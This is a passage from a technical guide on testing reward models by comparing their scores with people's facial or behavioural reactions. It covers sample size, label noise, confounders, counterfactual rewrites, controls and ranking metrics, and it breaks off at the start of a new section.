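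Turns from one conversation are not independent, however. Some conversations get high rewards throughout, and some people stay cheerful from start to finish. The intra-class correlation (ICC) measures this as the share of all variation that lies between conversations rather than within them. If every conversation has m turns, the required number of turns grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1) × ICC of the reward × ICC of the affect label

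The two correlations multiply because a high-scoring conversation distorts the gap only if it also has an unusual share of positive labels. If every conversation had the same mix of labels, a high-scoring one would raise both groups' average scores equally.

With 50 turns per conversation and ICCs of 0.2 for reward and 0.5 for affect, the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 5.9. The test therefore needs about 27,000 turns, or 540 conversations, compared with 92 conversations if the turns were independent.

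When labels are expensive, it is better to use more conversations and label fewer turns from each. With 10 turns per conversation, the factor is only 1.9, and the tester needs about 870 conversations but fewer than 9,000 labelled turns.

The ICCs here are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them. For the video calls that Lee and colleagues used for GELI, these values imply that a test set of 50 calls could reliably detect only gaps above about 0.26. But the measured gaps varied much less across the three GELI test sets than this calculation predicts, so clustering was probably weaker in that data. A tester should estimate both correlations from a few dozen conversations before choosing a sample size.

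### Resampling whole conversations

The interval around the gap also has to allow for clustering, and a simple method is the cluster bootstrap. The tester draws 540 conversations at random with replacement from the original 540, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and computes the gap from all their turns. The tester repeats this 2,000 times and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the gaps as the interval.

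Resampling single turns instead of whole conversations would make the interval too narrow, by a factor of √5.9 ≈ 2.4 in the example. If the same people appear in several conversations, the tester should resample people. In *EmoPhone*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) resample whole participants when they compare models that predict momentary feelings from phones and wristbands. Their data consist of 53,139 reports of those feelings from 282 students.

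The method works poorly with a handful of conversations or people, since a few unusual ones can dominate every draw. It also accounts only for chance in which conversations the tester collected, so labelling errors related to the reward can still produce an interval far from zero.

### When to look for the reaction

A label can describe a facial reaction accurately but be attached to the wrong turn. Suppose the classifier is perfect, but only 60% of reactions appear during the turn that caused them and the other 40% appear during the next one. If the rewards of neighbouring turns have a correlation of 0.2, the gap for late reactions is only a fifth of its true size. The measured gap is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68 times the true one, so a gap of 0.18 shrinks to 0.12. Classifier errors would reduce it further.

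A longer window catches more late reactions but also takes in reactions to whatever comes next. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, could start a two-second window of brain recordings when the person saw whether the robot had made a mistake, because the experiment fixed that moment. For conversation, which has no such moment, *Acoustic and Facial Markers of Perceived Conversational Success in Spontaneous Speech* (2026) divides video into five-second windows regardless of who is speaking, since people also show emotion in the pauses between turns. That is sensible for comparing two speakers' faces, but a reward test still has to link each window to a turn.

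With a chatbot, reading time adds to the delay before a person reacts. They may react to the first line of a long answer or not until the last. It is reasonable to measure smiles from when the answer appears until the person begins to type, although longer answers then give people more time to smile. Measuring the share of that time they spend smiling, rather than whether they smiled at all, reduces this problem.

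The tester should fix the window in advance because so many choices are reasonable. If the true gap is zero, a single test has a 2.5% chance of finding a significantly positive one. Trying five windows and keeping the best result raises this chance to 12% if the results are independent, and to somewhat less if the windows overlap. The tester can use a pilot sample to choose the window, provided they pick the one whose labels best match what people report feeling, not the one that gives the largest affect gap.

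### How reliable the signals are

Software recognises visible smiles well. In *WELD* (2025), a dataset of workplace video, a program agreed with trained face coders on 88% of 1,000 frames. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.84 between the program and the coders and 0.89 between the two coders. Other expressions are harder to recognise. *Emotional engagement and perceived empathy in live vs. automated psychological interviews* cites one commercial program's recognition rates as 91% for happy expressions, 35% for sad ones and 1% for fearful ones. If a test counts only happy faces as positive, mistaking fear for surprise doesn't change the result, because both go into the comparison group.

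Software can recognise smiles accurately and still be a poor guide to whether people are pleased. In *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) filmed 148 people watching funny, sad and frightening clips. Their software's joy scores agreed closely with a human rater's (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the correlation between joy shown on the face and reported joy was only 0.43. For sadness it was 0.14, which could be chance. These correlations compare different people, so they are lower partly because some people show more on their faces than others do.

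Faces may reveal even less when people talk to a machine. *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026) describes 20 people who each talked twice with an AI agent through Amazon's Alexa. They mostly reported feeling happy, calm or attentive, while the face classifier mostly detected disgust and anger. The study attributes this to a "poker face", the serious look people have when they concentrate. The classifier was right in 23.8% of the cases it could have got right, compared with 16.7% for guessing. That percentage matches 5 correct answers out of 21, which is too small a sample to show whether the classifier is better than guessing, but the shift towards negative labels is clear.

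*Affective Computing for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Gunes and Churamani, 2023) reports the same error in people doing office-like tasks. Models trained on public face datasets, such as the AffectNet database behind GELI's labels, classified concentration as surprise or negative feeling. An affect test would then count a pleased person who is concentrating as "other", which lowers the test's sensitivity.

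The Alexa study also used a language model to infer emotion from what people said, and the model was right in 45% of cases. It recognised happiness well but often mistook the subject of a story for the speaker's mood, labelling someone who cheerfully recalled a fright as afraid. A text-based reward model might be swayed by the same words, so the more accurate label is not necessarily the better one for testing it.

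People also find emotions hard to judge. In *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026), four annotators relabelled selected turns from four standard datasets. Kappa was 0.43 on the dataset where they could use more than the text, and 0.29, 0.27 and 0.14 on the others. They chose between several emotions, which is harder than separating pleased from not pleased, so agreement on a two-way label would probably be higher.

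In some settings, observers' labels agree even less with people's own reports of their emotions. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) reports agreement of 0.21, on a scale similar to kappa, for emotions in customer-service dialogues. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) compares observers' ratings of recorded speech with the speakers' own. In a dataset where speakers rated their feelings right after talking, agreement was about 0.30 for valence and about zero for arousal. In another, where actors rated themselves after watching their recordings, it was 0.78 for valence and 0.56 for arousal. Watching a recording puts speakers in much the same position as observers, so the higher figures may overstate how well observers recognise feelings. Language models predicted speakers' valence much better, at up to 0.8, when people talked about something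 that mattered to them personally. If that carries over, labels should be more reliable for advice about a family quarrel than for a request to convert units.

Averages over many people give much higher correlations. In *Smartphone monitoring of smiling as a behavioral proxy of well-being* (2025), Poh, Liao and colleagues, all employees of Google's parent company, analysed 405,448 short clips that 233 people's phones had recorded during ordinary use. Average smiling on each day of the week correlated at 0.92 with happiness in a national poll, and the pattern over the day correlated at 0.80 with an earlier survey. But the poll and the survey had asked other people, and the 0.92 was calculated from only seven points, one for each day of the week, with a 95% interval from about 0.54 to 0.99. The result shows that people smile more on the days of the week when happiness is higher nationally,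 but not how often a person who smiles at a given moment is pleased.

Brain signals are hard to fake. Kim and colleagues used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp, to detect the brain's response when someone notices a robot's mistake. Their classifier was typically right 70% to 90% of the time, though barely better than chance for some of the 12 participants. If one action in five is a mistake and the classifier is equally accurate on mistakes and correct actions, accuracies of 70% to 90% give attenuation factors from 0.27 to 0.67.

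Kim and colleagues then used the brain signal, together with rewards for success and penalties for collisions, to train a simulated robot arm. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts, compared with almost none without the brain signal and 54% with a carefully designed reward. So a noisy signal can still be useful. However, the researchers replayed old brain recordings from people watching a different robot, rather than recording people as they watched the simulated arm.

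Agreement figures like these give a rough estimate of the sample size needed. If a classifier labels turns positive about as often as people are really pleased, the attenuation factor equals the correlation between the label and the true state. The table assumes that people are pleased in 20% of turns, the true standardised gap is 0.18, and clustering is the same as in the earlier example.

| Labels | Measured gap | Independent turns | Conversations of 50 turns |
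|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.18 | 1,500 | 180 |
| Sensitivity 0.7, specificity 0.9 | 0.10 | 4,600 | 540 |
| Correlation of 0.3 with the true state | 0.054 | 16,800 | 2,000 |

The last row may be too pessimistic, because some of the disagreement comes from errors in the self-reports. Still, a test on a hundred conversations with labels of this quality would probably find nothing, even if the reward model was good.

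### Do faces reveal feelings?

Psychologists have long disputed how reliably faces show emotion, and the low agreement between faces and self-reports is relevant to that dispute. Paul Ekman and his colleagues argued from cross-cultural studies that certain facial expressions convey the same emotions everywhere. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues replied that facial movements do not reliably indicate particular emotions, because people express the same emotion in many ways and make the same movement for many reasons. Choi and colleagues conclude from this review that faces often show whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant better than they show which emotion it is, and they scored faces that way.

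Some later work finds a more consistent link between emotions and facial movements. For *More than just smiling* (2026), Manokara, Teulings and colleagues filmed 163 people recounting times when they had felt each of 22 positive emotions, from amusement to gratitude. For 17 of the emotions, at least one facial movement was more common than it was across the whole set. The differences were small, though, and the method made them easier to find, because participants picked the few seconds in which they thought they had been most expressive. Smiling was distinctive of only eight of the emotions. Raised chins were more common when people recounted feeling determined, and raised eyebrows were more common when they recounted feeling hopeful.

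Poh and colleagues consider the link between smiling and joy fundamental, but accept that people also smile for other reasons. *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences* treats the face as a way of communicating and draws no conclusions about what the person feels.

The affect gap requires smiles to be more common when people are pleased and the classifier's mistakes to be unrelated to the reward, whether or not Ekman is right. Choi and colleagues' results support the first condition for people watching comedy. Barrett and colleagues' argument does less damage to the affect gap than to the assumption that a classifier will be as accurate in one setting as it was in another. The Alexa users who looked angry but were contented are a good example of why. Work such as Manokara and colleagues' also suggests that many pleased people will not be smiling, which reduces the test's sensitivity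 but need not bias it.

### Measuring the errors on a sample

A tester can check some of the test's own labels instead of relying on borrowed error rates. One way is to ask people how they felt at randomly selected moments, some the classifier labelled positive and some it labelled "other".

Checking only the positive labels takes less work and is more common, but it leaves the NPV unknown. In Farahat's data this would have been badly misleading, because most of the positive labels were right and the damaging errors were the remote jobs the model missed. Even when a positive label contradicted the employer's record, the record was wrong 86% of the time.

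Whoever supplies or codes the true state should not see the rewards. In Farahat's audit, a person's judgments of which jobs were remote varied with pay about three times as steeply when they could see the salaries as when the salaries were hidden, although the sample was too small to be sure of the difference.

Suppose the tester checks 200 labels of each kind and finds the PPV of 0.64 and NPV of 0.92 from the example. The factor is then 0.56, with a 95% interval from about 0.48 to 0.64 if the checked turns are independent. Dividing the measured gap of 0.10 by the factor gives 0.18, with a range of 0.16 to 0.21 from the uncertainty in the factor alone. The tester should also report the measured gap, because the division is valid only if the label errors are unrelated to the reward.

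The tester can check that condition with the same sample by comparing the rewards of the pleased turns that the classifier caught with those of the ones it missed, and doing the same for the turns that didn't please. But 200 "other" labels will contain only about 15 missed turns. Reliably detecting even a difference of half a standard deviation would take about 40, which means checking more than 500 labels. With a sample that large, the tester can also correct the gap without assuming anything about the errors. Farahat does this by calculating the averages in the checked sample twice, once with the classifier's labels and once with the true states, and adding the difference to the averages from the full data.

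## How to rule out confounds

Even with perfect labels, an affect gap can come from something other than the answers. Suppose a test covers 1,000 turns of small talk and 1,000 turns of troubleshooting. The reward model scores every small-talk turn 1.0 and every troubleshooting turn 0.0, whatever the assistant wrote. People look pleased in 40% of small-talk turns and 10% of troubleshooting turns.

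| | Score | Positive turns | Other turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | 1.0 | 400 | 600 |
| Troubleshooting | 0.0 | 100 | 900 |
| Mean score | | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Every turn within a topic has the same score, so the affect gap within each topic is zero and the scores don't separate good answers from bad ones. Across all topics, however, the affect gap is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, the standardised gap is 0.8 and the AUC is 0.70, which would look like an excellent result.

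Topic is a confounder here because it influences both the affect label and the predicted reward. The affect gap is a difference between two conditional averages, so it can appear even if affect has no effect on the predicted reward. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) calls this calculation the naive method when people use it to find out which features of a text a reward model responds to.

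If a reward model reads only the text up to the end of an answer, how the person feels afterward can't affect the score. If scores still differ by more than chance between answers that leave people feeling good and answers that leave them feeling bad, the difference must come from something that influences both the score and the feeling, or from how the tester collected the data. The tester hopes that the shared cause is the quality of the answer and has to rule out the other explanations.

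### The likely confounders

Topic is the most obvious one, but several others work in the same way.

The user's earlier mood can affect both the reward model's score and the user's expression after the reply. A cheerful user writes a cheerful message, the assistant replies in the same tone, and the reward model gives the warm reply a high score. The user smiles after the reply, but was already smiling before it. Centring on reference responses helps here too. The tester can also label the user's expression in the seconds before the reply and compare only turns that began in the same mood.

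Speakers differ in how much they smile and in what they write about. Someone who smiles easily and mostly asks for jokes adds many positive labels and perhaps many high scores, while a serious person who asks about taxes adds few of either. Position in the conversation is another confound because people tend to be friendly when they say hello and goodbye, and those turns are easy to answer well. Meta's users, for example, often gave a heart as they were leaving.

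The wording of the answer is a harder confound to rule out. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten public reward models a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, in one word. They had each model score every token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary as an answer. The vocabularies had roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens. They then compared the scores with two standard lists that rate words by emotional tone. Positive words consistently scored higher than negative ones.

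When the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher, so the models' scores depended partly on whether a word suited the question, not only on how positive it was. But people rarely ask an assistant for something unpleasant, so positive words will probably raise the score in most conversations.

Some evidence also suggests that reward models rate emotional words more highly than people do. Christian and colleagues compared ten reward models with rankings from EloEverything, a website where some 12,500 people had chosen between pairs of things, people and concepts from Wikipedia. The voters' top item was the universe, which the reward models ranked about 320th on average. Five of the models put unconditional love first. Kendall's tau between the human ranking and a model's ranking averaged 0.29, so they put about 65% of pairs in the same order. The voters saw pictures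 and were not a representative sample, and a one-word answer is very different from a normal reply, so we can't tell how much tone matters in a conversation. But if warm words both raise the score and make people smile, a reward model can have a positive affect gap because of vocabulary alone.

The same study found that common words scored higher than rare ones. For the prompt about the best thing ever, this effect was statistically significant in all ten models, but in only two after the researchers controlled for sentiment. Positive words are more common in English, which seems to explain much of the apparent preference for common words. For the prompt about the worst thing ever, the same adjustment raised the number of models with a significant effect from seven to eight, so controlling for a confound can change a result in either direction, depending on the prompt.

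Answer length is another obvious possible confound. *CoLD* (2025) studies models that score each step of a mathematical solution, and treats a step's correctness and length as causes of its score. It corrects for length by estimating what the score would be at a fixed reference length. In an affect test, a longer answer may score higher and also give the person more time to smile. It may also be more complete, in which case part of the apparent confounding reflects real quality.

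### Comparing like with like

The simplest remedy is to stratify by topic, computing the gap within each topic and then averaging the results. In the small-talk example, this gives the correct answer of zero. Stratifying works only if turns within a topic are comparable and the topic labels are accurate. Suppose a classifier mislabels 20% of the turns in each topic. The gap is then 0.21 among the 1,000 turns it labels as small talk, 200 of which are actually troubleshooting, and 0.36 among the turns it labels as troubleshooting. Both gaps should be zero, so a tester who trusted these labels would wrongly conclude that the gap remains after adjusting for topic.

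Comparing each person only with themselves removes the effect of everything about the speaker that stays the same, including things nobody measured. For each person, the tester subtracts the average score in other moments from the average score in pleased moments, then averages the results over people. People who always look pleased, or never do, contribute nothing. This works only if a person's pleased and other moments are otherwise alike, which won't be true if they smile during small talk and frown during troubleshooting. If there is enough data, it is therefore best to compare moments from the same person on the same topic.

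Regression can adjust for many factors at once. The best example for reward models is Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, who wanted to know which features of an answer a reward model had learned to reward. They took 160,800 pairs of answers from a public preference dataset made by Anthropic and had GPT-4 Turbo label each text for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were what the dataset was meant to teach, and the other 17 included eloquence and positive sentiment. They then fitted

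reward = α(prompt) + sum of β(feature) × feature + error

where each feature is 1 if the text has it and 0 if not. They call β the feature imprint. It estimates how much higher the reward is when a text has the feature, with the other features held constant.

Revel and colleagues compared two versions of a reward model, one trained without this dataset and one trained with it. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, and the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. For scale, the second version's rewards ranged from −8.5 to 6.2. Training on the dataset moved the model towards its intended target, but the model still scored eloquent answers higher than other answers with the same labels.

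The term α(prompt) is a separate constant for each prompt. It absorbs the free constant left by comparison training and everything else the two answers to a prompt share, such as the topic, the speaker and the mood of the conversation so far. An affect test usually has only one answer per prompt, so it can't use this term. It can instead use a constant for each person or conversation and add the affect label as a feature. The label's coefficient is then the adjusted affect gap.

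Regression can rule out confounds only if it includes every confounder and each is measured well and modelled in the right form. The SEAL labels are a weak point, as Revel and colleagues acknowledge, because other language models would have labelled some features differently. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice on 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model got wrong both times. Either the human choices in the second group were poor, or the two models share some mistakes.

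A regression also hides differences between groups unless the tester looks for them. Suppose the gap is +0.3 in small talk and −0.1 in troubleshooting, with the same shares of pleased turns as before. A regression that adjusts for topic gives a single gap of 0.19, because it weights small talk more heavily, where the labels vary more. The tester would miss that the reward model fails on troubleshooting, which is probably the more important task.

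### What not to adjust for

Adjusting for more factors is not always better. Suppose a reward model correctly gives 1,000 good answers a score of 1 and 1,000 poor answers a score of 0. Good answers solve the person's problem 80% of the time, and poor ones 20% of the time. People are pleased 60% of the time when their problem is solved and 10% of the time when it isn't.

Of the 700 moments when people were pleased, 500 followed good answers and 200 followed poor ones, so their mean score is 0.71. The other moments have a mean of 0.38, so the affect gap is 0.33. Good answers please people by solving their problems, so comparing only cases with the same outcome would remove a real gap. Among solved problems, 80% of the answers were good whether or not the person was pleased, and among unsolved problems, 20% were good in both groups, so the gap is zero within each outcome.

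The arithmetic is the same as in the small-talk example, so the tester needs to know the order of events to decide which adjustment is right. The topic came before the answer, while the solution came after it and because of it. As a rule, the tester should adjust only for things that were already settled when the answer appeared. That excludes the user's next message, the number of later turns and whether the user said thank you.

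Length and tone are harder to treat as confounds because they are part of the answer. A good answer may be long because it covers everything, or warm because the situation calls for it. It therefore makes sense to report the gap with and without adjusting for them. If the gap disappears after adjusting for tone, it may still come from better answers, but it isn't evidence that the reward model responds to anything beyond tone.

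### Rewriting the answers

A tester can change the tone and measure how the score changes, instead of adjusting for tone statistically. Revel and colleagues had a language model rewrite a random 1% of their pairs in a different style while keeping the meaning. The reward model agreed with the human choice on 74% of these pairs before the rewrite and 71% after. The odds of a new disagreement were 13% higher when the preferred answer had become less positive in tone, and 12% higher when the rejected answer had become more positive.

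Rewriting a text changes more than the tester asks for. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which uses rewritten answers as training data, says it is intractable to produce the ideal rewrite, in which one attribute changes and everything else stays the same. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever else they asked it to change. If it turns a badly typed negative review into a positive one, the new text may score higher because the typos are gone.

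Their method, RATE, deals with this by rewriting twice:

1. Take a set of answers and label each for the attribute of interest, such as positive or negative tone.
2. Have a language model rewrite each answer to the opposite value and change nothing else.
3. Have it rewrite the result back to the original value.
4. Score both rewrites, and ignore the score of the original.
5. Subtract the score of the negative version from that of the positive version, and average over all answers.

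Let e be the average effect on the score of everything the rewriter changes by accident. For an answer that starts out positive, comparing the original with one rewrite gives

original − (negative version + e) = effect of tone − e

whereas comparing the two rewrites gives

(positive version + e) − (negative version + e) = effect of tone

In one example, Reber and colleagues tested an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. It scored −5.6 when rewritten to start with a consonant, and still scored −5.6 when rewritten again to start with a vowel. The first rewrite alone would suggest that the initial vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but the second shows that the difference came from the typos. Over the whole set, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as they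 added more typos, while the RATE estimate stayed close to zero.

The researchers ran a similar test on a sentiment classifier, which judges only whether a text is positive, so its output shouldn't depend much on length. They selected reviews to make length increasingly correlated with positive sentiment. The naive estimate of length's effect rose with this correlation, while RATE's estimate again stayed near zero.

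The choice of method also mattered for real reward models. Naive estimates were much larger than RATE's for length, complexity and helpfulness, but smaller for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the bias of reward models towards long answers may be mainly an artefact of naive comparisons. If so, length is a smaller confound for an affect test than it appears. But the sentiment result suggests that tone influences scores more than a naive comparison indicates, which would make tone a larger confound.

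RATE depends on two assumptions. The accidental changes must be the same on average in both directions, and their effect on the score must add to the attribute's effect without interacting with it. If accidental changes raise the score by 0.3 points when the rewriter makes a text positive but by only 0.1 when it makes a text negative, RATE overstates the effect of tone by 0.2. *RewardExplainer* (2026) gives some reason to doubt the first assumption. GPT-5-mini, acting as judge, rated simple rewrites at 9.38 out of 10 when they added an attribute and 7.97 when they removed one. A second judge gave 9.44 and 8.43. These ratings cover overall quality, so the weaker rewrites may have failed to remove the attribute rather than made more accidental changes. A procedure that guides the rewriter with evidence from the text reduced the difference, to 9.60 against 9.32 with the first judge.

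Some texts also have no sensible opposite. When Reber and colleagues asked for a change of sentiment in a neutral question about folding clothes, the rewrite described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size". They recommend reading a sample of the rewrites and using the method only where the attribute makes sense. The method is inexpensive; rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost them about $60.

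A tester can use RATE to estimate how much of an affect gap comes from vocabulary. Suppose a warm tone raises the score by 0.5 standard deviations, and 60% of the positive turns have warm replies compared with 40% of the others. Tone then contributes 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.10 to the standardised gap. If the measured gap is also 0.10, tone would account for all of it, and the gap would not be evidence that the model scores good answers higher for any other reason.

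### What a randomised experiment would add

The tester can have a language model rewrite an answer, then observe how a person feels about the new version. The tester can't directly change a person's feeling about an answer from annoyed to pleased while leaving everything else the same. Even if that were possible, the reward model's score wouldn't change, because the feeling isn't part of its input.

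In a randomized experiment, the assistant writes several answers to each request and the reward model scores them. A computer randomly chooses whether to show the user the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring answer, and the tester compares how often people are pleased in the two groups. Random assignment makes topic, speaker, position and earlier mood the same in both groups on average, whether or not anyone measured them. The free constant in each prompt's scores doesn't matter either, because the model only has to rank answers to the same prompt.

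The experiment estimates how much more often people are pleased as a result of getting the answer the model scores higher. To detect a rise from 20% to 25% in the share of turns where people are pleased, it needs about 1,100 independent turns in each group for 80% power, and more if the labels are noisy. An answer can affect the person's mood for several turns, so it is simplest to randomise one answer per conversation or keep each conversation in the same group throughout.

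Randomising which answer people see doesn't separate quality from tone, because the higher-scoring answers may also be warmer and longer. The tester can partly solve this by choosing pairs of similar length and tone. A second experiment could show people either an answer or a warmer version with the same content, to measure how much tone alone pleases them. Neither experiment shows that people are pleased for good reasons, since flattery could please them in both.

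The test also gives half of the users an answer that the developers expect to be worse, which is ethically acceptable for film recommendations but not for medication. For sensitive topics, the tester can compare the two highest-scoring answers instead, although the difference in people's reactions will be smaller and harder to detect.

### When only some people react

Voluntary feedback adds another problem, because it depends on people's willingness to act as well as on what they think. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe it with a simple formula. Let Y* be 1 if the person likes an answer and T be 1 if they are inclined to act on their view, for example by copying the answers they like. The tester sees only

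Y = Y* × T

A person copies an answer when they both like it and act on it, so not copying can mean that they disliked the answer or that they liked it and did nothing. Wang and colleagues point out that people often copy good answers to factual questions but rarely copy anything from a casual conversation, however much they enjoy it.

If people copy some kinds of answers more often than others, copied answers can have a higher mean reward score than the rest even when people are equally satisfied with every kind. Suppose the reward model gives a score of 1 to 1,000 answers to factual questions and 0 to 1,000 casual replies, and people like half of each group. They copy 60% of the factual answers they like (300) and 5% of the casual replies they like (25), and nothing else. The mean score is then 300/325 = 0.92 for copied answers and 700/1,675 = 0.42 for the rest, a gap of about 0.5. A tester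 who could observe satisfaction directly would find no gap, because liked and disliked answers both have a mean score of 0.5.

Stratifying by type of request solves the problem in this example because people's willingness to copy an answer depends only on the type. It won't help if that willingness depends on the answer itself. People are more likely to copy an answer that contains a table or a block of code, and a reward model may give such answers higher scores.

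Wang and colleagues instead trained one model to estimate how likely a person is to like an answer and another to estimate how likely they are to give feedback. They tested this on three public sets of rated answers, hiding most of the ratings to imitate voluntary feedback. On UltraFeedback, the resulting reward model explained 52% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 15% for a model that treated silence as dislike. The figures were 31% and 12% on HelpSteer, and 79% and 55% on PKU-SafeRLHF. The advantage was largest when few satisfied people gave feedback.

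The method has a weakness that simulated data may not reveal. Suppose people copy 30% of answers of a certain kind. They might like half the answers of that kind and copy 60% of the ones they like, or they might like all of them and copy 30%. Both cases produce the same copying rate, so the data can't distinguish between them without further assumptions. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that the estimated probabilities are correct.

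If testers can contact users, it is simpler to ask a random sample of them for their opinion, including people who would otherwise have stayed silent. If most of them reply, the sample also shows how willingness to act varies with the type of request and the answer. Filming avoids the problem among people who agree to it, because the camera records all of them, but they may differ from people who don't agree.

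### Controls to run

After these adjustments, the tester should check whether the procedure finds a gap where there shouldn't be one. The most common negative control is to shuffle the affect labels randomly across turns, recompute the gap, and repeat this 1,000 times. The shuffled gaps should centre on zero. If they don't, there is probably an error in the code. If the real gap lies well outside the range of the shuffled gaps, chance is an unlikely explanation.

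Shuffling all the labels together can't detect a confounder, because it also breaks the link between topic and mood. In the small-talk example, the shuffled gaps would be close to zero, and the real gap of 0.4 would look highly significant. The tester should also shuffle within each topic. Small talk then keeps its 400 positive labels and troubleshooting keeps its 100, so every shuffled gap in the example is exactly 0.4. The real gap is no larger, so it comes entirely from topic. Because turns from one conversation resemble each other, swapping whole series of labels between similar conversations is safer than shuffling single turns.

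Another useful comparison is a scorer that only counts positive and negative words. Kind words can please people, so this scorer may well have a gap too and isn't strictly a negative control. The comparison tests whether the reward model's standardised gap is clearly larger. In Lee and colleagues' video-call data, RRD, which learned only from the surveys, had a smaller raw gap than the model trained on the sentiment of the words. The two models may use different scales, but there was no sign that RRD had learned anything about listeners' reactions beyond tone.

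The last control pairs each reply with someone else's prompt before the reward model scores it, while the affect label stays with the reply. Most replies are then irrelevant, so a model that judges whether a reply answers the request should lose most of its gap. If the gap stays about the same, it comes from the reply alone, for example from its tone or length.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this with reward models for mathematics in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. The researchers then repeated the selection with the question removed, and again with questions and solutions shuffled. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on four sets of problems.

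| Reward model | No selection | Right question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork 7B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama, scores whole solutions, best of 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama, scores each step, best of 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Removing the question made little difference. With the wrong question, the two Llama models did no better than no selection. The Skywork models started with an advantage of only two or three points over no selection, so their drop was much smaller. The larger one lost nearly all of its advantage and the smaller one lost about half, although differences this small could be due to chance.

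Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models score solutions on consistency rather than on whether they solve the problem. But the Llama models' result with the wrong question is what a tester should hope for, because a model that compares the solution with the question has no basis for choosing when the two don't match. It is more worrying that the first Llama model kept about 70% of its advantage without a question, since this means most of the information it used was in the solution. Some of that information is legitimate to use, because a solution can contain visible mistakes and often repeats the question.

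In an affect test, it is best to swap prompts within a topic, because a reply about cooking to a question about tax is too easy to recognise as wrong. The tester should divide both gaps by the standard deviation of the scores in the original test, because scores may vary less when all the replies are irrelevant.

The opposite control keeps the real prompts and replaces every reply with the same neutral sentence, such as "I see." Any gap that remains between the scores then comes from the conversation before the reply, through its topic, its mood or the speaker's way of writing. In the small-talk example, where the score depends only on the topic, this control would give 0.4 again.

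## How the check compares with other tests of a reward model

The affect gap is a difference between two averages, so it misses any error that leaves both averages unchanged. Other tests check for such errors in the ranking of individual behaviours, in the match between an answer and its prompt, or in the scores of equally good answers. Most need no cameras or sensors. But they compare the reward model's output either with choices people make between options on a screen, as with held-out preference accuracy, or with a standard that doesn't come from people.

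### Ranking whole behaviours

If someone ranks several attempts at a task, a tester can check whether the reward model's totals put them in the same order. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, express the result as a number from −1 to 1, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC). A trajectory is one complete sequence of steps, such as a conversation from the first message to the last. The formula is Kendall's tau with a correction for ties:

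TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward model put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the model's totals, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

Suppose someone watches four attempts to book the same trip and ranks A best, then B, C and D. The reward model's totals are 9, 4, 6 and 4. Four of the six pairs are in the right order (A above B, C and D, and C above D). B and C are the wrong way round, and B and D tie. The TAC is therefore (4 − 1)/√(6 × 5) = 0.55.

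If the person looked pleased after A and B but not after C and D, the affect gap in these totals is 6.5 − 5 = 1.5. Swapping the totals of A and B leaves the gap at 1.5, but the TAC drops to 0.18 because the best attempt now scores below C. The affect gap can't detect an error among attempts that all pleased the person.

The TAC depends only on order, so raising A's total from 9 to 90 would not change it. The size of a reward matters when behaviour is unpredictable, and Muslimani and colleagues allow for this by also ranking mixtures of outcomes. In their driving example, a safe trip earns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. These rewards rank the three outcomes sensibly, but a driver who crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is more than the 0 for staying parked. Someone who would rather stay parked disagrees with the reward on one of the six pairs among these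 four options, so the TAC is 0.67. An affect test could easily miss this problem if the recorded trips contained no crash.

The trajectories should all begin in the same situation. Shaping changes each trajectory's total by −Φ(start), so it can't change the order of trajectories with the same start. With different starts, it can. If two trajectories have totals of 5 and 4, and Φ is 3 and 0 at their starts, the totals become 2 and 4, which reverses their order. Muslimani and colleagues prove that shaping preserves every ranking only if the behaviours share the same distribution of starting states. Similarly, single answers should be compared only with other answers to the same prompt, which also cancels the free constant.

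In a study of 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, participants picked a reward function that produced good behaviour 41% more often when they had the TAC than when they saw only the reward functions. This result is encouraging, but the study was small and used a single toy task.

### Adding steps between good and bad

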